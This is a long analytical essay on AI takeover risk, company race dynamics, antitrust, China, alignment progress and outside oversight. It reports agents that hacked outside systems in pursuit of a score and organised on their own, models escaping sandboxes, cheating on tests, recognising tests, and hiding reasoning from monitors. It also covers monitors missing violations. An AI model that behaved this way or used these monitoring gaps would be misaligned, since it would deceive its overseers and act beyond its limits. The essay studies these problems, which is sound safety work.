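These cases are strong evidence for the first step towards a takeover. Training can produce agents that pursue a score by means their instructions forbid, and that continue after recognising that those means are forbidden. The cases also show that agents can organise themselves without being told to, which weakens the hope that many separate agents would check one another.

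The goal was shallow, because the aim of passing a test ends with the test. A takeover needs an aim that lasts, or a group of agents that keeps handing it on. The Hugging Face agents kept handing theirs on for several days. When one agent's budget was running low, it passed its notes to another with the same task and more time. An agent that is trying to get a high score also has a reason to control whatever sets the score, which at an AI company means the company's own computers. A shallow goal therefore does not make a takeover impossible, but nobody has yet seen agents try to keep control after their task was over.

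The larger gap between this incident and a takeover is in capability. The agents got into two companies' systems, and OpenAI did not notice for days. But they misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them, ignored one another's requests, and never achieved what they set out to do. Hugging Face ended its part of the incident by cutting off their access. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own model elsewhere. People recovered easily from the incident, but they could not recover from a takeover.

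Amodei forecasts that a swarm could soon take over the internet, which he thinks might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that AI becomes more capable while alignment does not improve. That assumption is sensible for a company deciding how much security to buy, but it is less certain as a prediction, since OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is impossible. Even damage on that scale would fall well short of an AI takeover if people could clean up the affected computers afterwards.

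These incidents are also poor evidence that a model in ordinary public use would do the same, because OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives its public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

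They are much better evidence about where a takeover would probably start. OpenAI's agents were running inside the company, which had left the protections off. Even a hundredfold reduction would also leave some attempts if there were enough agents. If 1% of 30,000 agents would attempt an attack, the reduction would cut the number of attempts from 300 to three, and the message board began with one. It is also unclear whether the reduction would hold for a model trying to get around its safeguards, as the Hugging Face agents often did with automated security checks.

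How far all this should move someone's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of such incidents if a takeover is coming ÷ chance of them if it is not).

Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5%, and thinks incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that isn't, should raise that estimate to about 9.5%, because the odds go from 5:95 to 10:95. To reach 90%, the incidents would have to be 171 times as likely. Nothing in them justifies that ratio, because badly tested software with weak safeguards would also produce break-ins in a world where people stay in charge. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected AI's failures to be gradual and visible, have reason to put the ratio not far above one. Someone who had been confident that agents would never knowingly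 break their instructions, or never organise on their own, has to change their estimate much more.

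## Whether one company's restraint lowers the risk

A company can accept that takeover is a serious danger and still refuse to slow down, arguing that a less careful rival would then build the dangerous system first. This argument is behind most of the weakened promises in safety frameworks. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that whenever one company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they all think a slowdown would make AI safer.

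Some people reply that other companies would follow the example of restraint, which would make the rival less careless. Others say the rival is careless partly because competitors are chasing it, so companies that race help create the danger they cite as their reason for racing. All of these claims are about how competitors respond, and a small calculation shows how much that response affects the risk.

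### A race between two developers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two companies are trying to build the first AI able to take over. The careful company's system would carry a 10% risk of takeover and the careless company's a 30% risk. The careless company has a 0.3 chance of finishing first, and whichever system comes first decides the outcome. The total risk is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

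The careful company could slow down and use the time to halve the risk from its own system. If the delay raises the careless company's chance of finishing first to 0.5, the total risk still goes up slightly. The table compares this case with others.

| Case | Careful company's risk | Careless company's risk | Chance that the careless company finishes first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 30% | 0.3 | 16% |
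| Only the careful company slows | 5% | 30% | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Both slow | 5% | 15% | 0.3 | 8% |
| Neither can make its system safe | 90% | 90% | Any | 90% |

If q is the careless company's new chance of finishing first, slowing alone lowers the total only while

(1 − q) × 5% + q × 30% < 16%, which means q < 0.44.

Anthropic's case for dropping its general pledge to halt assumes that pausing could push q past a threshold like this one. Amodei's wish for a law that binds every company follows from the difference between 17.5% and 8%.

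People who believe in setting an example dispute the careless company's 30% risk, because they think a rival's restraint could lower it. Even if q, the careless company's chance of finishing first, rose to 0.5, cutting its risk to 27% would bring the total back to 16%, so the example would need only a small effect. The same calculation applies if racing creates the danger, since a company under less pressure might take more care. If its rival left the race altogether, the careless company would be certain to finish first, and it would need to take much more care, because the total would fall only if its own risk dropped below 16%.

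MIRI's view is close to the last row, where both systems would probably kill everyone. A careful company then has no reason to protect its lead. But stopping alone doesn't help much, because the other company carries on, so MIRI wants an international agreement. Kapoor and Narayanan would reject the set-up, since they don't expect any single system to determine the outcome.

That assumption is also the model's biggest weakness. If the careful company wins, the careless one can still finish a year later, and its 30% risk returns unless someone has found a way to stop or contain its system. Finishing first is therefore worth less than the table implies, and the case for racing is weaker. The model also leaves out measures that reduce risk without slowing a company down, and takeover is the only harm it counts. Someone who also fears an authoritarian government having the best AI would see more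 reason to avoid losing.

A more formal version, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It models two countries, one ahead of the other, and allows the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the value of winning. Each country has one threshold of harm above which it would pause if its rival also paused, and another above which it would pause even if its rival kept racing. These thresholds and the gap between the countries determine which of four "worlds" results. In the first, both countries pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains, both would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up.

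If rival AI companies want to pause but distrust one another, a promise they can verify may be enough. If they would race regardless of what others did, only a law or a change in their view of the danger would help.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay gave up

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's decision to begin its next pretraining run at least six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gave the estimate on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group wants a far longer delay, and in July 2026 it called for putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

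The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. It is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In the same model, a waiting period slows progress more because it applies to one new system after another. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first would arrive about two months later and the second about three and a half to five months later. These figures assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

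Gould and Bostock ran the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results are a useful check on the arithmetic but can't confirm the model's assumptions.

Those assumptions are uncertain. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Evidence on how much AI speeds up research is also weak. One of the group's forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), used surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much faster AI made their coding. Their answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over normal speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which would mean it doubled about every two months. The forecasters suspected that employees overestimate the gain. After adjusting for an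 unusually strong model, they estimated a doubling time of three and a half months, though one of them preferred five.

The estimate also measures time rather than risk. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. If this work prevents theft of the models' weights, it will be worth far more than three days.

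The small figure undermines both the defence of racing and the claim that Anthropic made a large sacrifice. A company that loses three days gives its rivals little advantage. Suppose the delay raised the careless company's chance of finishing first from 0.3 to 0.31. The total risk would stay at 16% if the careful company cut its own risk just slightly, from 10% to about 9.7%. Anthropic may have lost more commercially, since releasing a product six weeks late can lose customers even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

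### The "race to the top"

Amodei's case for staying at the front depends on other companies copying Anthropic's good practices. He thinks a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but he admits that it also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October he wrote that holding back its Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

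Several safety practices have spread between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes all three testing their models for dangerous abilities by late 2024, when no binding American rule required it. Embedded evaluators are the clearest case, because OpenAI promised to admit them the same day Anthropic made that promise. Amodei writes that the White House has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic still withhold some access, which thezvi attributes partly to their need to protect trade secrets.

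Anthropic isn't responsible for all of this. METR proposed the idea behind the frameworks, and OpenAI paused its training in August, about two months before Anthropic disclosed a delay, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies may respond faster to their own embarrassing accidents than to a competitor's good example.

Companies also follow each other's bad examples. The leading companies all weakened their promises to pause, and several cited their rivals' behaviour in their policies as a reason for doing less. In 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced stricter safeguards, it also lowered the standard they had to meet, so that they no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, was unsure, because the company had not said how many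 employees could get that access.

The practices that spread mostly did little to slow companies down. A company can publish a framework, run tests and admit evaluators while it trains its next model as fast as before. Keeping a promise to pause could have made a company fall behind its competitors, and companies weakened those promises. The race to the top therefore explains well how testing and disclosure improved, but so far there is little evidence that it can slow anyone down.

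A shared practice also doesn't guarantee a careful decision. Rodriguez says outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe. Astra recognised about half of their tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, but OpenAI still released the model. In 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had warned that without hard constraints a company can easily talk itself into cutting tests short "to stay in the race", Mint reported.

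### Competition law

Companies that distrust one another could agree to slow down together, but in the United States the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. Courts judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

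An agreement to hold back better models closely resembles a limit on output. If a court treated it as illegal "per se" under antitrust law, a safety defense would probably fail. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but that would not be an agreement to slow down.

The Act applies to agreements, so it doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone. Holland & Knight notes that admitting evaluators doesn't require coordination with competitors either. But a court now has a case about the line between acting alone and acting together. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives'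 public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the AI antitrust class action (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Although the ruling doesn't mean there was an agreement, the lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to discourage an executive from announcing a slowdown and inviting rivals to follow, which is how leading by example is supposed to work.

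*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson thinks "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk to them.

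In much of the public disagreement about antitrust law, people are discussing different kinds of cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already allows legitimate work on safety and security. Officials also point to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says this statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can therefore be fairly confident that the law lets them warn one another of a dangerous flaw, but much less confident that it lets them agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

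Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption from antitrust law but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision, doubted that the law lets regulators weigh safety against lost competition.

A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). So a favourable answer may not last, and it wouldn't stop consumers from suing. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of these problems, because companies would not need to agree among themselves.

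### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the company now has public shareholders who may object to a slowdown. Its prospectus had warned them that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The share price rose on the day of the delay, but this is weak evidence that shareholders approve. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise still suggests investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious cost, though they might react very differently to a year-long one.

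Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal room to weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. However, the law firm Holland & Knight lists directors' duties among the legal risks of joining a pacing arrangement.

### China

Even if American companies agreed among themselves on restraint, they could still worry about China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Whether a slowdown would allow that depends on the size of the American lead and on how fast Chinese companies could advance without American companies to follow.

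ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by one estimate should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close much of the gap by training models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and by copying methods and buying training materials that American companies have already paid to develop. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

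If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies make no progress for six. If Chinese companies kept their full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. If half their progress came from following American companies, they would advance by only three months' worth, and the lead would shrink to four months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

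But American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If those safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would already be relying more on their own research.

A lead of this size could allow a delay of months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, although he puts the gap with China at only 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American companies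 would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to thezvi, Amodei now backs three bills on the subject. A longer lead would give American companies more room to be careful, but the controls may make an agreement less likely. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the race model from Leuven, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see losing control as worse than it had thought, rather than when it has fewer chips.

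China's first reaction was hostile. The state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of governing AI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators agreed more American curbs would only spur Chinese companies on. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" doesn't help either, since in the model a larger prize for the winner makes any agreement harder to reach.

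The two governments have nevertheless begun to cooperate a little. Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, and the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't limit what anyone builds, but early news of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could persuade a government that its own companies' agents might do the same. For that to happen, each side would have to report incidents that embarrass its leading companies, and the companies would have to notice them faster than OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack.

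## Whether more time would make AI safer

A delay lowers the risk only if researchers use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly now, though it would not have in 2023, because current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He added in November that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company in a hurry will skimp on all three. thezvi calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

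Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, doubts that a year or two would be enough even if AI speeds up the research. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AISI, told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods companies now use is sure to work on systems much smarter than people. If those methods don't work, studying them for longer won't help.

A small calculation shows how these objections differ. Suppose there is an even chance that the present kind of research could ever work on superintelligence. Suppose also that, if it can, researchers have a 20% chance of finishing the job in any given year. The chance that they have succeeded after n years is

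0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

That comes to 18% after two years and 45% after ten, and it never exceeds 50%. Lifland objects that the yearly chance is low, which calls for a longer delay. Irving's objection is about the 50% ceiling, which a delay can raise only if someone uses the time for a different kind of research.

### Evidence that alignment is improving

Researchers who share Amodei's optimism expect to learn by trial and error. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can gradually improve their safeguards as their models improve. Another researcher quoted there, Garriga-Alonso, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and recover. He doesn't believe a single new model could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly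 during training and have so far been only modestly better than their predecessors.

The best recent evidence for this view is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. The company put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the model usually had to choose between finishing its task and respecting its limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

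| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Across 1,800 scenarios, violations fell from about 700 with Mythos 5 to about 56 with Mythos 5.2. The models were only five months apart, so a year or two of such progress would help a great deal.

An AISI study published in July also suggests that developers can influence this behaviour. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks. All five cheated, but the more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how a company trains and aligns a model than on how capable the model is, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

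Anthropic's own estimate of the risk rose over the same months. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" and found its behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1 and kept it there for Mythos 5.2. So the model with by far the worst score in the table had the lowest risk rating. Anthropic had learned in the meantime how much its earlier tests could miss, and its newer tests may miss problems too.

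### Models that suspect a test

Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that it was in a test. It considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This weakens the sandbox result, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

To see by how much, suppose that Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios. If a is its rate of violations when it suspects a test and b is its rate when it doesn't, then

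0.96 × a + 0.04 × b = 3.1%.

If suspecting a test makes no difference, the model breaks out 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects one. If it never breaks out when it suspects a test, then b, its breakout rate when it doesn't, is 3.1% ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. The same score could therefore come from a model that almost always respects its limits or from one that usually ignores them when it doesn't suspect a test.

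The second possibility is extreme, and the table has some evidence against it. Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but did almost as well, so suspicion probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. Also, a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Models seem to tell tests from real work, though imperfectly. In an OpenAI study from November, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). So a company can't assume that a model will behave in real use as it did in testing.

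Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) describes another OpenAI finding, about models that score high on "metagaming", or roughly, thinking about the test instead of the task. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A model that thinks a sandbox is a puzzle may break out because it believes it is supposed to.

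OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Anthropic also uses outside testing, interpretability research and monitoring during training. This is sensible because a model that recognises tests is less able to tell which of its ordinary work someone will review later. But Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic expects the problem to grow as models improve.

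### Reasoning that no longer shows

When researchers doubt a test result, they can read the model's chain of thought to find out why it behaved well, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how oversight could deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

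One of these properties is that models have to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI tests this with mathematics, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best of the models tested. A model that can reason more without writing it down can also do more planning that no monitor reads.

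Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In a March 2026 study, researchers at OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to change their written reasoning in specified ways, such as by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out what they are told to leave out, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its tests didn't measure how often models do this unprompted.

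AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so its success rate over all runs was about

0.36 × 45% ≈ 16%.

AISI ran this on a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1% because AISI measured whether the model could escape, while Anthropic measured whether it would do so without being told to. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to escape than Mythos 5 was, which is an improvement in alignment. But it is also better at escaping than earlier models, so a company has to depend more on the model's good intentions,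 which are harder to verify than its abilities.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved", and AISI sees no sign that the trend towards harder monitoring will reverse by itself. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

These findings affect when a delay would be most useful. The gold mine Amodei describes exists because current models misbehave visibly and often write down their reasons. If their successors reveal less, researchers will learn less from each month spent studying them. That favours slowing down now, while the evidence is still fairly easy to read.

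### Whether the lessons would carry over

Irving also wants to slow down now. He thinks the most likely time for superintelligence to arrive is within two or three years, but hopes it takes ten or twenty. He doubts that studying current models will be enough, and has disagreed with Amodei about this since at least 2018 or 2019, when they worked together at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected something to change once models passed the human level, and all the evidence would come from before that point.

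Irving gives an example from around 2022, when he worked on a Google DeepMind model called Sparrow. The team had trained it to answer factual questions and to avoid saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that a more capable model may understand that the rule applies to poems too, but he doesn't want to rely on that. When he recently asked Claude Fable about his rental contract, it refused to answer because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

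Neither story proves much about superintelligence. Irving's argument about human supervisors is stronger. A Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Once models surpass their human supervisors, the supervisors become the weak opponent, and a model may learn to satisfy them instead of doing the job well.

Debate between AIs is supposed to prevent this by having one model expose the other's errors. Beth Barnes tested the idea with people at OpenAI. Pairs of debaters argued over the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the problems. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that the honest one suspected a flaw but couldn't find it, then asking where the flaw was. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that any method in which AI helps people supervise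 AI could have the same problem.

Researchers can't learn from today's models how serious this would be, because the models' debates fall apart after a few turns. A company could therefore study them for two years without encountering the problem. Irving would spend much of that time on other work. Researchers could describe a superintelligent system mathematically and try to prove whether a training method would keep it honest. They could also design small experiments that produce a difficulty before it appears in full-sized models. Resolution, which Irving co-founded, plans to do both.

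He also suggests a use of time that requires no new discoveries. Some safer training methods might be 2 to 10 times slower than the usual ones, so a company couldn't use them in a close race but could during a slowdown. This is perhaps the most practical use of a delay, provided that the safer methods turn out to exist.

Irving concedes that the companies' current mix of training for good character, AI-assisted supervision and close monitoring could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that it will. The lack of such an argument is enough to justify spending on other approaches, but it doesn't establish that the current ones must fail, which some advocates of a halt believe.

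A long delay would also lead to deaths that better AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Irving replies that people have barely learned to use the models they already have, and could keep finding valuable uses for them even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years. This argument is weaker for patients whose cure depends on a better model, though it is a good one for the economy as a whole.

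### Having AI do the safety research

A short delay might be enough if AI could do much of the safety research. If AI let safety researchers work five times as fast, a year's delay would give them five years' worth of progress, which would largely reconcile Amodei's timetable with Lifland's.

AI already does some safety work that people could not do. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, the company searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, which would have taken one person about 380 working years at five minutes a transcript. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

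Irving thinks mathematical work on alignment may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. Evidence on AI doing AI research also suggests that checkable work is easier to automate. METR found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not automate all of Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, Anthropic told METR that the model could solve a clear majority of a set of research problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

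Research also takes judgement, and Mythos 5.2 did less well at that. In biology trials, Anthropic observed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A biologist can find out in the laboratory that an idea doesn't work, but a researcher who overestimates a method for aligning superintelligence may not find out until someone builds a superintelligence.

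Misalignment makes this worse, because an AI doing safety research may have the flaw it is supposed to find. Even without plotting anything, a model that has learned to earn credit for finished work could report that a training method is safe because that is the result its supervisors want. In AISI's July study, models admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time when asked. AISI warned that cheating is especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where success is hard to verify.

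People could check a sample of the work. Suppose that 2% of an AI's safety results are wrong in ways that matter, and that a team examines 50 of them at random. The chance that at least one bad result is in the sample is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the team recognises only half of the bad results it sees, the chance of catching one falls to about 39%. Barnes's debates suggest that recognising bad results may be the harder part.

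Companies could have other models do the checking, but those models may share the first one's blind spots. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which an earlier OpenAI model had broken the rules. It missed 51% when it could also read that model's full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI has not explained the difference or disclosed the number of records. The reasoning may have persuaded the monitor. This is only one comparison, and reading the reasoning helped monitors in other studies, but it gives companies some reason not to leave a model to supervise a related one.

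AISI's leaders raised the wider problem in a letter to Britain's prime minister, published on 30 November. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use AI for the checking too, and the mistakes it misses could carry over into the next generation of models. This may happen soon. AI already plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, and the average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do almost six working days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia (2026). AISI's leaders say they don't know when or how much AI development will speed up, and much of their data comes from the companies' own estimates.

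Another weakness of the plan is that an AI able to speed up safety research can usually speed up capabilities research too. If both go five times as fast, safety research is no closer to catching up. Anthropic tried to separate the two when training Mythos 5.2 by limiting the model's gains in some skills that help build stronger AI, such as designing better language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5. But the model's general coding ability, which is useful for both kinds of research, was unaffected. A company can avoid this problem more directly by giving its agents safety work and keeping them off capabilities work, which is roughly what Amodei's waiting period would require.

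How much to rely on AIs for safety research therefore depends on the task. Searching millions of transcripts for known kinds of misbehaviour is a good use of them, because people can plant examples and count how many the AI finds. Writing proofs is too, although people still have to judge whether the mathematics describes the real system. Deciding whether a new training method is safe enough for superintelligence is a bad task to delegate, because a wrong answer might look exactly like a right one. Later models will be better at all of this work, but if AISI's trend continues, people will find it harder to tell whether the models are doing it honestly.

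## Whether outsiders can check what companies do

When a company delays a model or promises to watch its agents closely, usually only its own staff can see whether it keeps its word. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from that report, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

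Outsiders have four main ways to find out sooner:

| Check | What outsiders can see | Who chooses them | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, staff and unreleased models, within agreed limits | The company | None, but they can publish |
| Public grading | Published documents and companies' answers to a survey | The organisation that grades | None |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company and its auditor agree on | The company | None for the auditor |
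| State and EU law | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus some audits and tests | Governments choose regulators, companies usually choose testers | Mostly fines, though the EU can restrict sales |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation has a precedent in banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends its programme with this comparison but admits it is imperfect. The biggest difference is that evaluators are at an AI company by invitation, while a bank can't turn away its examiners, who work for a government agency that can order it to stop a practice.

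Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October, about a month after Amodei promised to admit evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details would leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but Clubic says the company will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

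Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in a few narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. But earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, the only one NDTV names in the top of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

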